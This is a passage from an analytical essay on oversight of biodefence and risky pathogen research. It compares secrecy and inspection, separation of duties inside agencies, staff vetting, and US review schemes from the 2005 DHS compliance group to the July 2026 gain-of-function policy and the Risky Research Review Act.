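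Tucker and Enemark argue from how states usually behave, and neither names a government that began a weapons programme because of American biodefence, so it is hard to show that the projects provoked anyone. The better-documented harm is that the secrecy gave other governments an excuse. When the United States accused Russia of violating the BWC, the Russian foreign ministry replied by pointing to the large number of high-containment laboratories in America, according to NTI's *United States Biological Overview*.

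### An open programme and a hidden one

The United States had earlier tried something closer to what Leonard wanted. After 1969 the Army's biodefence work was unclassified, though the intelligence behind it stayed secret and officials could classify results that affected national security. Okutani found that USAMRIID's publications rose from a few dozen a year around 1970 to about 100 a year in the 1980s. Foreign scientists worked at the institute, and joint projects led to new vaccines and field trials abroad. The trials gave researchers more confidence that the vaccines worked. The government described its threat studies in detailed annual reports to Congress.

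The United States kept some of its activities secret. In 1975 a congressional investigation found that the CIA had kept a small stock of toxins that Nixon had ordered destroyed. The Army also went on making dry anthrax powder at a proving ground in Utah, killing much of it before use, and the public did not learn of this until after the 2001 disclosures. Even so, a foreign scientist could learn far more about American biodefence in those years than about Soviet biodefence.

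The Soviet government signed the BWC in 1972 and the following year set up Biopreparat, outwardly a state pharmaceutical organisation that developed vaccines. The military funded it to develop new biological weapons, and this work was easy to hide because vaccine and weapons production overlap. Western intelligence badly underestimated the programme. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain, and his account led British and American analysts to double their estimate of the number of Soviet weapons facilities.

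Secrecy also protected the programme from Soviet leaders. In May 1990 President Gorbachev issued a secret decree to halt Biopreparat's weapons work. Koblentz describes how its head, General Yury Kalinin, got a loophole into the text that allowed funding to continue, then withheld the decree from the directors of his institutes. A foreign government that had trusted Gorbachev's sincerity would have been wrong about what the laboratories were doing.

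American openness neither exposed the Soviet weapons programme nor stopped it. Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, recalled in his 1999 memoir that "We didn't believe a word of Nixon's announcement." The United States was destroying its stockpile and some 2,200 researchers and technicians were losing their jobs, but Alibek and his colleagues thought the Americans were just hiding their work better. This is one man's recollection, and Soviet leaders may have had other reasons for wanting the weapons. Similar distrust continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. Leitenberg quotes Chinese military authors who thought the United States was keeping a "latent capability" at USAMRIID, the most open part of its programme.

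Contact between scientists did not help much either. In the 1980s Joel Dalrymple of USAMRIID travelled to Novosibirsk to talk about his vaccine research, and scientists from nearby Vector came to listen. They could learn about his work without revealing their own. Openness by one side can reassure states that are willing to believe it, but it does not show that side what other laboratories are doing.

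### What an observer can infer

An example with illustrative figures shows why some kinds of evidence change an observer's mind more than others. If an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain state has an offensive programme, then among 1,000 states like it, 100 would have offensive programmes and 900 defensive ones.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 states are offensive and the rest are defensive, and that 90% of the offensive states and 60% of the defensive ones have a secret threat laboratory. If an observer discovers such a laboratory, the chance that its owner is offensive is 90 out of 630, or about 14%, up from 10%. Now suppose that 20% of offensive states and 80% of defensive ones would accept intrusive inspection. Only 20 of the 740 states that accept are offensive, so accepting lowers the chance that a state is offensive from 10% to about 3%.

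| What the observer sees | Offensive states | Defensive states | Chance of an offensive programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret laboratory | 90 | 540 | 14% |
| Accepts inspection | 20 | 720 | 3% |
| Refuses inspection | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Secret laboratory, accepts inspection | 18 | 432 | 4% |
| Secret laboratory, refuses inspection | 72 | 108 | 40% |

Secrecy adds little suspicion here because most defensive states are secretive too. Inspection is more informative because an offensive state has much more to lose by accepting it. For the same reason, refusing inspection raises more suspicion than having the laboratory. The last row probably overstates the danger, since it assumes that defensive states with secrets are as willing to admit inspectors as those without.

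The United States was in that position in 2001. A few weeks before the three projects came to light, it had rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the BWC. Administration officials told the New York Times that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for the rejection. Asked whether the projects and the rejection were connected, Clarke said "Absolutely not", but her own objections to the draft included the information it would reveal about American biodefence.

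How strongly a secret laboratory suggests an offensive programme depends on how common such laboratories are among defensive states. If only 10% of those states had them, finding one would raise the chance of an offensive programme to 50%. Each defensive state that adopts the practice makes it a weaker warning sign and makes real offensive programmes easier to hide, which is what the European official feared.

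Inspection reassures other states only if it could catch a cheat. If inspectors were so easily fooled that 60% of offensive states would let them in, a state's acceptance would lower the probability that it was offensive only to about 8%. In 2002, after an American official accused Cuba of offensive research, Fidel Castro said: "The doors of our institutions are open." A group from Washington then toured nine sites in three days. By Leitenberg's count, they saw only five of the eleven relevant institutes that Cuba had listed, and two of the four with high-containment laboratories. The organisers never claimed the tour was an inspection, and a tour like this should hardly change an observer's suspicions either way.

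Even good inspection cannot quickly win over a hostile observer. An observer who starts out 90% sure that a state has an offensive programme would still be about 69% sure after the state accepted inspection. Alibek's colleagues may have started out near 90%, and Nixon had offered them an announcement without inspections.

### What openness gives away

Openness can help an attacker. National security officials under both Clinton and George W. Bush opposed the draft agreement because they thought it would give adversaries a "road map" to America's most serious vulnerabilities. Silence probably made people safer in the case of the water-supply threat that Okutani describes.

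Leitenberg criticises the secret projects, but he also supplies the best evidence for this objection. For years a US government agency sold declassified reports from the old offensive programme cheaply to American and foreign buyers. Many contained production methods for some of the most dangerous agents. The government withdrew a large number of them only in 2002. Leitenberg was certain that they would "directly and substantially assist" any country trying to make biological weapons, and he thought officials should never have released them.

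Tucker proposes that the United States declare all its biodefence projects, including classified ones, but leave out details that would help an attacker. Any agency that wanted more secrecy would have to justify it. The events of 2001 give this some support. When reporters at the briefing asked Clarke whether the disclosures had done any harm, she said she did not think the level of detail had harmed the programme.

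A list of titles and locations would have spared the United States the embarrassment of the omissions, but a suspicious government would have learned little about intent from it. A state with an offensive programme can publish a list too, as the Soviet Union did with Biopreparat's vaccines. To judge whether the anthrax work was defensive, an inspector would have wanted to know how much of the strain the laboratory made, what it did with the strain and how the vaccine performed, but the vaccine's performance was what the Pentagon had most reason to hide.

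## Dividing duties inside the organisation

A dual-role organisation can divide duties among its own staff before it shows anything to outsiders. Shops and banks have long had one employee handle the cash and another record it, so a cash handler who steals has to persuade a colleague to falsify the books.

### What the rules forbid

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made dividing duties a principle of computer security in a 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under their principle of separation of privilege, a system should need two keys, held by different people, organisations or programs, so that one accident, deception or breach of trust is not enough to open it.

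David Clark and David Wilson borrowed more directly from accounting in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). When a company buys goods, separate employees authorise the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorise the payment. Someone who did all four could pay a friend for goods that never arrived. Clark and Wilson's basic rule forbids anyone who creates or certifies a procedure from carrying it out on real data. The programmer who writes the payment software may not use it to make payments. The rule still lets people work alone, as long as nobody controls the whole process.

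The two-person rule for American nuclear weapons is stricter. At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is with a weapon or certain critical components, and each must know enough to notice if the other does something incorrect or unauthorised. A guard who does not understand a technician's work therefore does not count as the second person.

A laboratory needs both kinds of rule. At USAMRIID in 2001, Clark and Wilson's rule would have required someone else to keep the record of anthrax shipments, and the two-person rule would have ended solitary work at night. Good records alone would not be enough, because microbes multiply, so an inventory of vials, unlike one of warheads, cannot show that nobody has taken a sample.

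### The arithmetic of two people

Clark and Wilson accepted that separation fails when employees collude, and suggested choosing at random who works together. To illustrate how much random assignment can matter, suppose that 100 people have access to a dangerous design and that each has a 1% chance of being malicious.

Suppose an organisation has 100 staff, each with an independent 1% chance of being malicious. If one person can do harm alone, the risk is the chance that at least one person is malicious, which is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If harm takes two people, who may choose each other, the risk falls to 26%, because the organisation is now also safe when exactly one person is malicious, which has a 37% chance. If the organisation instead divides its staff at random into 50 fixed pairs, and harm takes both members of the same pair, the chance that both are malicious is one in 10,000 for a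 given pair and about 0.5% for at least one of the 50.

Requiring a second person removes more than half the risk, and stopping people from choosing their partners removes nearly all of the rest. The 26% figure is somewhat pessimistic, because a malicious employee who looks for an accomplice may approach an honest colleague and be reported.

All three figures assume independence, meaning that one person being malicious does not make anyone else more likely to be. But colleagues can recruit one another, share political or religious loyalties and defer to the same boss.

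| Rule | Assumption about staff | Chance that somebody can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can act alone | Independent | 63% |
| Two people, who choose each other | Independent | 26% |
| Fixed random pairs | Independent | 0.5% |
| Fixed random pairs | A malicious person's partner has a 20% chance of being malicious too | 10% |
| Fixed random pairs | Independent, but one honest person in ten would not object | 10% |
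| Any of these rules | All 100 follow one leader, who has a 1% chance of being malicious | 1% |

Modest shared loyalty makes random pairs about twenty times as risky, and so does modest deference. Random pairing can separate a few friends, but it cannot help if the whole organisation shares the loyalty. When everybody follows one leader, the risk is low because only one person has to stay honest, but adding a second person does not reduce it.

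Fixed pairs also have a drawback, since partners who work together for years may become friends. Rotating partners reduces that risk but eventually pairs malicious employees with each other. If the organisation drew new pairs every week, two malicious employees would have about a 14% chance of working together at some point in a year, though they might not recognise each other as malicious.

### The Homeland Security review

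Organisations can divide decisions about research in a similar way. In August 2005 the Secretary of Homeland Security, Michael Chertoff, directed his department to check its research against arms control treaties. Staff had to check each project before the department funded it, and again if it changed significantly or raised a concern. Okutani describes the early years of this system. So does *Ensuring Compliance With the Biological Weapons Convention* (2009), the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's report on a February 2008 meeting of officials and outside experts.

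A review began when the project leader submitted the project summary and the checklist of twenty-two yes-or-no questions. A compliance office, whose reviewers included microbiologists, economists and intelligence analysts, reviewed the answers and asked for more information when needed. The legal review checked the project's purpose, agents and equipment against Article I of the BWC. The office also considered whether a lawful project would look suspicious to outsiders or was "too risky" to be worth doing.

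The office then put the project into one of three categories:

- Category 1 projects raised no concern.
- Category 2 projects might look like a treaty problem, for example because they studied how to produce or spread an agent or would produce data on a critical vulnerability. Using certain equipment or facilities put a project at least this high.
- Category 3 projects included all those that involved one of the seven kinds of research of special concern, and most of those that used agents on the government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. A project could also fall into this category if its quantities, equipment or methods raised questions about intent.

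Every project went to the Compliance Review Group, a committee of senior officials that met two or three times a year. The Deputy Secretary chaired it, and its members included the department's chief lawyer, its head of policy and the Under Secretary for Science and Technology. Members read a summary of two or three paragraphs for each Category 1 project. The compliance officer briefed them in person on Category 2 projects. For Category 3 projects, the scientist or programme manager also briefed them, and every member had to sign the decision.

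The group could approve a project only if all its members agreed. If they could not agree, the Secretary would decide, but no case had gone that far by February 2008. Each approved project received a letter, which its manager had to keep on file. The letter required a new review if the work changed significantly. The department told its scientists that working without approval might break the law that makes biological weapons a crime.

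Under this system, work generally could not start without approval, and a single member could hold up a project. The system also produced a written record of who had agreed to what, which some of the informal consultations over the secret projects of the 1990s had lacked.

Its main weakness was the position of the Under Secretary for Science and Technology, who ran the directorate that contained NBACC and paid for its research. The same official was the group's executive secretary, who had to make sure that it heard about any project that raised a concern. The compliance office belonged to the same directorate, so the researchers and the people who checked them ultimately had the same boss. Okutani nevertheless calls the office's reviewers "totally independent" of the researchers, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the department kept the office apart from the research offices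 so that managing research and checking it would not become confused.

In the computer security paper *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) propose testing separation of duties by asking which parties could actually bring about a harmful action, rather than by looking at job titles. In their analysis, a second approval adds no real separation if the first party can change the approver's rules, supply everything the approver sees, switch the approver off or find a way around. They work for a security company and apply the test to its own product. The normal route to an action in that product needs the cooperation of five separately controlled parts of the system, but someone who can replace a security certificate needs only three.

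By this test, the Homeland Security arrangement did fairly well on rules, because the Secretary had set them and the Under Secretary could not change them alone. It did worse on information, because the group's members worked mainly from summaries that the directorate's own researchers had written and its compliance office had sorted. They had about 150 projects to consider each year, or some 50 to 75 at each meeting. They could ask for a closer look at a Category 1 project, but they would first have needed to spot something wrong in a summary of a few paragraphs.

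The Under Secretary had set up the compliance office and could presumably have reorganised it. If part of the department considered a Category 1 project urgent, the compliance officer could also recommend that members let it begin and approve it afterwards. This exception is reasonable for harmless work, but the directorate's own office decided which work was harmless.

Scientists from outside the department had little power to make up for this. In 2007 Battelle, the contractor that ran NBACC's laboratory, set up a scientific advisory council to review the laboratory's work. Its members, whose names were not public, could say that a project worried them or might worry others, but they had no authority to recommend changes, such as using less of an agent in an experiment.

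None of this shows that the group approved anything it should have stopped. The public does not know what most of the projects were, so an outsider cannot tell whether the system worked well or had never faced a difficult case.

### How other programmes divided the decision

The Defense Department spent $913 million on biodefence in 2007, compared with Homeland Security's $136 million, but had a looser system for checking treaty compliance. Each part of the department certified its own compliance and sent an annual report to a central treaty manager. The manager could question a project, and a review group could meet if someone asked it to. However, projects began unless someone stopped them, and filing a report did not count as approval.

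Britain relied even more on individual judgement. Its defence laboratory at Porton Down had 227 biodefence staff in 2007 but no formal treaty review. Scientists who were unsure about a project asked the laboratory's own arms control adviser, who could consult the Ministry of Defence or the Foreign Office but rarely did. The laboratory's scientists had asked for clear written guidance, and the ministry was preparing some, but each scientist would still decide whether a project needed review. This works for honest scientists who recognise a problem, but a malicious scientist would not ask for a review, and an enthusiastic one might not think to ask.

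In Canada, a committee of three experts from outside government audited the military's biological and chemical defence work every year. They received briefings on every project, including secret ones, visited the laboratories and examined records and stocks. Staff could talk to them in private and away from the site. The committee published its findings on the unclassified work. The heads of the defence department and the armed forces chose the chair from the committee's members, but the chair chose new members from nominees of scientific societies.

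Germany's armed forces did no secret biodefence research and had only 15 to 20 projects in any year. They had no formal review of treaty compliance, but a scientific council that included civilians and foreigners reviewed proposals, state authorities inspected the laboratories, and parliament received an annual list of projects that used genetic engineering. The military also published the topics and aims of its medical research. It kept this research in Munich and work on protective equipment in Munster, which divided the expertise between the two sites.

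Homeland Security had the best means of stopping a project before it began. Canada's reviewers were the most independent, but they normally audited projects already under way. Germany avoided much of the problem by having no secrets of this kind, though that is easier for a small programme that concentrates on medicine and protective equipment than for one that also investigates new threats. British officials thought threat research raised the most acute treaty questions, and it was hard to discuss in public because intelligence reports often prompted it.

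Participants in the 2008 meeting disagreed about whether other government agencies should formally review such work. Many thought this unnecessary because respect for the treaty was part of the agencies' culture and informal contact between them would reveal problems. They also feared delays and cost. Others replied that an agency has a conflict of interest when it reviews its own projects, and proposed outside review only for the few that came close to the treaty's limits. The second group had the better argument, because informal contact had not alerted the White House to the Pentagon's germ plant in Nevada, and a review limited to difficult cases would not slow down ordinary vaccine research.

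### Vetting the staff

Dividing duties works better when fewer staff are malicious. In the earlier example, halving each person's chance of being malicious would only reduce the risk from people acting alone from 63% to 39%. With fixed random pairs, it would cut the risk to a quarter of what it was, because a pair is a threat only if both partners are malicious.

Before the anthrax letters, American rules on dangerous microbes dealt mainly with laboratories that sent them to one another. The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 extended control to anyone who held them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Congress wanted laboratories and individuals to report promptly which listed agents they had, and to tighten security, including by limiting access and screening staff. The FBI now checks people against criminal, immigration and other records before they can work with these agents. These checks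 can find a past conviction but not a grievance that develops later. Since 2012, the rules for the most dangerous agents have therefore also required laboratories to assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access, and to keep assessing them afterwards.

A current case concerns what happens when someone who already has access comes under suspicion. On 15 October 2026 the inspector general of the US health department announced a review of staff vetting at Rocky Mountain Laboratories in Montana, according to Bureaucracy Times' *NIH Watchdog Opens Laboratory Vetting Review* (2026). The laboratories belong to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and include one of the country's few maximum-containment facilities. The review covers NIH's general procedures for staff with access to high-risk pathogens and the screening of scientists who may handle them. The inspector general has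 not yet reported any findings.

In January, officers at Detroit airport had detained two of the laboratory's scientists returning from the Republic of Congo with 113 vials. Prosecutors charged them in June with conspiring to smuggle biological material and lying to investigators. According to Congress's *Letter to Director Bhattacharya* (2026), addressed to the head of NIH, 17 of the first 20 vials tested contained deactivated mpox virus, one contained chickenpox virus and two contained human DNA. No court has found either scientist guilty, and the government has not said that any of the mpox virus was infectious.

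A whistleblower alleged that the scientists could still enter the laboratory after the airport incident. In May, Senator Tim Sheehy's office (2026) published his request for the inspector general to examine the laboratory's security and how NIH treats employees under investigation. Ordinary vetting focuses more on hiring than on whether employees under investigation should keep their access. Suspending people on every accusation may punish the innocent and discourage staff from reporting mistakes, but waiting for a verdict may let a guilty person keep access for years.

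One of the accused scientists headed a research section, and the other was a research fellow in it. Whether or not the charges were true, they would have satisfied a two-person rule even though one worked for the other. A laboratory that wants independent partners should not pair people with their own managers.

Vetting also gives power to whoever controls it, because an official who can withdraw access from a dangerous employee can also withdraw it from one who objects to a project. The Spokesman-Review's *American scientists see prosecutions as part of federal campaign against them* (2026) reports that some researchers regard this and other recent cases as attacks on scientists who study viruses, though their suspicion does not show that the charges are false.

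### When the leaders make the decision

The two-person rule for nuclear weapons applies to technicians and missile crews, but not to the president, who can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent. It prevents a crew member from starting a war alone, but was never meant to restrain the government. Homeland Security's review had a similar limit, because the Secretary, whose directive created the review, also had the final say on disputed projects.

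Dividing duties inside an organisation can be a strong safeguard against a lone insider, and a weaker one against a small group whose members cannot choose where they work. It cannot stop a decision that the leadership makes and the staff accept. The laboratories in the Soviet weapons programme were doing what their managers wanted, and a second signature would have come from someone else in the same programme.

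Dividing the work means more people know about it, and one of them may object or tell outsiders. This is a weak safeguard if an organisation is good at keeping secrets. Biopreparat had been running for some sixteen years when Pasechnik's defection revealed how large it was. The safeguard also depends on whom the staff can tell. In 2008 Australia's defence scientists were helping to draft a code of conduct that would commit each of them to report possible treaty violations to their senior manager, who might be the person who had ordered the work.

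## Taking approval away from the agency that funds the work

Requiring a second signature inside an organisation cannot stop a project that its leaders want, so legislators sometimes give the decision to a different organisation. The best-known American example is the Atomic Energy Commission, which from 1954 both promoted civilian nuclear power and licensed the reactors, while also being responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Critics doubted that an agency charged with making an industry succeed would be strict about its safety. In 1961 the commission gave its regulatory staff a separate chain of command, but both chains still ended with the same five commissioners.

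Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, declaring that it was in the public interest to separate licensing and regulation from the commission's other work. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing and inspection of civilian reactors. The development work went to the Energy Research and Development Administration, and in 1977 to the Department of Energy. Many of the regulators kept their jobs, but they now worked for an agency that was not responsible for promoting reactors.

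The weapons programme went to the development agency, which continued to oversee safety at its own weapons plants. The new regulator had a veto over power stations but no say over warheads. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to examine the weapons plants from outside, but the board can only make recommendations, which the Secretary of Energy may reject.

### Who chose the cases

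The United States long handled risky pathogen research much as it had handled reactors before 1974. Two experiments funded by the Department of Health and Human Services and published in 2012 altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble human ones. Some scientists thought the results showed which natural mutations to watch for, while others feared an accident or that somebody would copy the work. In 2014 the government stopped funding certain experiments of this kind, and in 2017 the department introduced a special review to decide which ones it could support.

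The review described in GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) covered microbes made more infectious or more harmful that could probably spread out of control and kill many people. An agency such as NIH first decided whether a proposal it wanted to fund was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use such a microbe. If so, the agency referred the proposal to a group at the department's headquarters, which weighed the risks and benefits. The group's recommendation to the agency was not binding, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*.

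The funding agency therefore chose which proposals the reviewers saw and what to do with their advice. At NIH's National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, an internal committee screened the proposals. It could tell researchers to seek the department's review, to change or remove the risky part, or to submit a new proposal. Removing an unnecessary risk is usually the best outcome, but it also let the institute and its applicants settle a difficult case before anyone else had looked at it.

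By January 2023 the department had reviewed only three proposals, all from NIH. By July 2025 the total was four, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). Researchers changed three of the projects to make them acceptable, and the fourth received no money. In two cases the reviewers suggested ways to increase the benefits and reduce the risks, but concluded that no safer method could feasibly answer the same question.

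NIH told GAO that in roughly the same years it supported some 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year on a list of especially dangerous agents. Most of these would not have qualified for the special review, which excluded unenhanced natural microbes, so the difference in numbers does not show that NIH was holding cases back. But GAO found in 2023 that the department could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should, because it had never defined "reasonably anticipated" and agencies could interpret the phrase differently. An agency that thinks an experiment is valuable has a reason to interpret it narrowly.

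GAO judges oversight by whether overseers can carry out reviews, share key information, have enough experts, are structurally separate from the organisations they oversee, and have the authority to enforce the rules. It concluded that the 2017 process did not fully meet these standards, and recommended that the department define the phrase and publish more about who did the reviews and how they applied the criteria. By December 2025 the department had done neither. GAO also found that the department's agencies were reporting the results of some risk reviews to other federal officials but not to the public. FDA officials said they were not required to publish this information.

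### The policy of July 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the White House had written new rules, and NIH suspended projects the following month. The United States Government (2026) issued the new rules on 20 July 2026 as the *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*.

The policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. This means work on a biological agent where the work could seriously harm society and aims at, achieves or runs a substantial risk of achieving one of seven results. These include making the agent more harmful, helping it spread, making vaccines or drugs less effective against it, and reviving an extinct one. Creating mirror organisms, which are microbes built from mirror-image molecules, counts as making an agent more harmful. The ban applies to any biological agent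 and doesn't rely on a list of named microbes.

A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could produce one of these results, though the researchers may not intend it. Agencies may fund this work, but only after an outside review to make sure that it does not belong in the banned category. A proposal goes through five steps:

1. The lead researcher decides whether the project falls into either category, and attests to the answer in writing before applying for money.
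2. The institution certifies that the application is truthful. If the project might be risky, a committee of at least five experts with no conflict of interest joins the researcher in a first analysis of risks and benefits.
3. The funding agency checks the attestations on proposals it is considering, and looks for risky projects that researchers have missed. For these and the declared ones, the institution prepares a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks.
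4. An "independent third-party review body", which serves all the agencies, studies the documents and sends the agency a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
5. The agency decides. If it funds the project, the institution's committee checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan.

The review body may also audit a random sample of up to 25% of the year's negative attestations, in which researchers state that their work is not risky. This is the policy's biggest improvement on the 2017 process, because reviewers can now find cases that the funding agency did not send them. But the policy sets no minimum, and even at 25% a false attestation would have a three-in-four chance of not being audited.

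Researchers who break the rules can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Funding agreements must also state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay, a term from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue for fraud. The review body must publish an annual report on its recommendations, leaving out anything that might compromise security, trade secrets or privacy.

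The policy applies to universities, the government's own scientists and contractor-run government laboratories, so as written it covers NBACC. It does not ban privately funded work, but institutions that receive federal life-science money must report such work to their main funding agency each year. Nor does it cover most purely computational research, including the use of software to design new agents. The outside review begins only when somebody proposes to make the organism, even though a genetic sequence can itself be a dangerous design. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor developments that involve both biology and artificial intelligence.

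### Testing the word "independent"

Under the policy, the funding agencies set up the review body. The policy does not specify who appoints the members, who pays them, how long they serve or who can remove them. All the agencies share one body, so NIH cannot fill it alone, and the body writes its own charter and criteria. Both arrangements help, but the agencies have a common interest in getting their projects approved.

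The body consists of "officials and subject matter experts" in fields from microbiology and ethics to law enforcement. It must supply the members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, but the policy does not define a conflict or require the body to make the names public. The policy also does not exclude officials of the funding agencies. An NIH official might gain nothing personally from a project and still want it to go ahead because NIH has spent years supporting the work.

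The agency makes the final decision. It could hardly fund a project that it agreed was dangerous gain-of-function research, but it could disagree with the reviewers about whether the definition applied, and the policy does not specify what would happen then. The annual report might embarrass an agency that ignored advice, but it has to cover only the recommendations, not what the agencies did with them, and it can omit secret work. The new body has less power over projects than Homeland Security's internal committee, where one member's objection could hold up a project until the Secretary decided.

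The head of an agency, after consulting the president's science and national security advisers, may ask for a review decision within 30 days if the research responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security. The research still has to be reviewed, but the agency may ask for a faster decision only if the benefits exceed the risks. It therefore has to judge the main question in the review before the reviewers have seen the project. In a secret programme, the reviewers may also depend on the agency's own account of the threat, although the policy lets intelligence and law enforcement agencies contribute information.

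The policy also states that it does not prohibit developing medical countermeasures against biological weapons. A footnote adds that reviewers should weigh a project's contribution to countermeasures against its possible harm. A defensive laboratory can cite both passages to argue for approval, though neither exempts it from review.

The Pentagon's 2001 plan to recreate a Russian anthrax strain shows how these clauses might work together. The strain had overcome a vaccine, so the plan would probably have gone to the review body under the 2026 policy. The Pentagon could have called it countermeasure research, asked for a 30-day review on national security grounds and, if the reviewers objected, rejected their interpretation. Even so, people other than the Pentagon's lawyers would have studied the plan in advance and put their advice on record.

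The arrangement is closer to the safety board for nuclear weapons plants than to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Like the review body, the safety board can only make recommendations, but it is a separate agency whose members the president appoints and the Senate confirms. The review body's position is also less secure because it rests on an executive policy that a later administration could rewrite. The 2026 policy replaced one from 2024, which had replaced those of 2012, 2014 and 2017.

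The agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the body. They do not seem to have announced its creation or membership by early December, though they may have set it up without saying so. Any delay matters to researchers because NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from July, keeps the projects NIH flagged in 2025 on hold until the body exists and agencies have issued their instructions, which were due in mid-November.

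### The Risky Research Review Act

A bill in Congress would go much further towards the 1974 model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would create an independent agency, the Life Sciences Research Security Board, with $30 million a year and up to 25 staff besides its director. No agency could fund high-risk life sciences research unless the board approved it by majority vote.

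The president would appoint the nine members after considering names from the leaders of two congressional committees. The members would be five scientists, two national security experts, a biosafety expert and an executive director, who must also be a distinguished life scientist and win Senate approval. Nobody who had been a federal employee in the previous three years could join. At most four members at a time could have worked for the main biodefence and intelligence agencies named in the bill, which include the Defense Department, Homeland Security and the infectious disease institute at NIH. The president could remove members only for reasons such as neglect of duty or misconduct, and would have to explain the removal to Congress.

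The board would also control which cases it saw. Applicants would attest, under penalty of perjury, whether their work was high-risk, and agencies would check their answers. Agencies would also have to notify the board 30 days before making any life sciences award, and the board could call in any of these proposals for review. It could demand secret records and overrule an agency's decision on whether a project was high-risk. If it approved a project, it would set minimum requirements for containment, security and staff vetting. Agency employees would be forbidden to influence its decisions, although each agency would supply at least one person to give it technical help.

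| | 2017 review | July 2026 policy | Risky Research Review Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether a project needs review | Funding agency | Researcher, institution and funding agency, subject to random audits | Applicant and funding agency first, but the board can overrule them |
| Who reviews it | Group in the health department | Body set up by the funding agencies | Separate agency with nine members |
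| Effect of the review | Recommendation | Recommendation | Binding decision |
| What the public learns | Some results, on a website | Annual report on recommendations | Annual report on each decision, with a secret annex |

The bill is weaker than the 2026 policy in one respect. An agency could request a faster review for research related to a public health emergency or a specific national security concern. If the board had not decided within 15 days, the agency could fund the work temporarily. Under the policy, an agency has to wait for the review body's recommendation even if it comes late. The bill's rule makes sense in an epidemic, but it would also let a secret defence project begin before the board had decided on it.

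The board could review earlier research to see whether agencies had followed the rules. GAO would periodically audit the board's performance, not the laboratories. The board would also have to brief Congress every quarter, and the leaders of the two committees would have the same security clearances as the board's members. This oversight is a real check on a body that would do much of its work in secret, though the president would still appoint all its members and head the agencies it regulated.

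Representative Morgan Griffith introduced the House bill in March 2025, and Senators Rand Paul and Gary Peters introduced a matching Senate bill. A Senate committee sent the Senate bill to the full chamber without amendment on 17 September 2025 (U.S. Senate, *Risky Research Review Act*, 2025), but it still needed votes in both chambers. The July 2026 policy set up a different body and did not mention the board, which suggests that Congress had not created it by then.

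### Delay and lost research

Many researchers dislike the new policy, including some who wanted stricter rules. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports fears that its vague wording could complicate the rules instead of clarifying them. A longer Chinese account, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), gives the views of two American scientists. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter control of such work, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert, believes the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general.

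Lipsitch's worry is easy to understand from the text. Research falls under the ban only if it could have "significant negative societal consequences", and reviewers are supposed to weigh those consequences against any contribution to countermeasures. A researcher has to guess the outcome before applying and faces a five-year exclusion for a badly wrong guess. Cautious researchers may drop useful projects that the review body would have approved, and those projects would never appear in its annual report.

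The ASM, a professional society for microbiologists, argues that shutting down such broad categories of research will make it harder to deal with infectious diseases. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would prefer to spend money on safer facilities and better training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Someone could accept these objections to the ban and still want an outside body, rather than NIH, to decide which experiments are safe enough.

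The suspensions of 2025 are the best evidence that controls can stop useful work. They affected 40 projects, and 虎嗅网 reports that about half concerned tuberculosis, a slow-spreading, treatable disease. Some of the research was on antibodies and had no direct connection with a pathogen. But the projects were suspended under a presidential order, before any outside reviewers existed. A competent review body might have released many of them within months.

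Outside review also has drawbacks. A 90-day wait may matter little to a five-year study, but much more in an outbreak. If cases double every week, they multiply about twentyfold during a 30-day expedited review, and more than fourfold in the 15 days after which the bill would let an agency proceed. Similarly, officials told GAO that during the COVID-19 pandemic they had hesitated to add the new virus to the government's list of controlled agents, because the reporting and inspection rules would have burdened the laboratories and hospitals testing and treating patients. The law allowed them to waive those rules for no more than 60 days.

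Reviewers may also become too cautious. If they approve an experiment that causes an outbreak, people will blame them, but if they block one that would have led to a vaccine, probably nobody will find out. A funding agency has nearly the opposite incentive, since it gets credit for discoveries. Moving the decision to an outside body replaces one bias with another. The bill tries to limit excess caution by requiring the board to consider a project's benefits as well as its dangers, and by giving scientists most of the seats.

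How much is lost through caution depends on how useful the research is, and experts disagree about that. GAO interviewed eight of them for its 2026 report. Seven agreed that gain-of-function research of concern, its term for work that could make a microbe more dangerous to people, had advanced knowledge of pathogens. Only four thought it had helped to produce vaccines or treatments. One of the other four argued that developers respond to diseases found in nature, and that nobody knows whether a dangerous mutation made in a laboratory will ever appear there. Seven also said that the research can pose safety and security risks. GAO's literature review found no outbreak that such research had definitely caused, though one expert was convinced that it had caused COVID-19.

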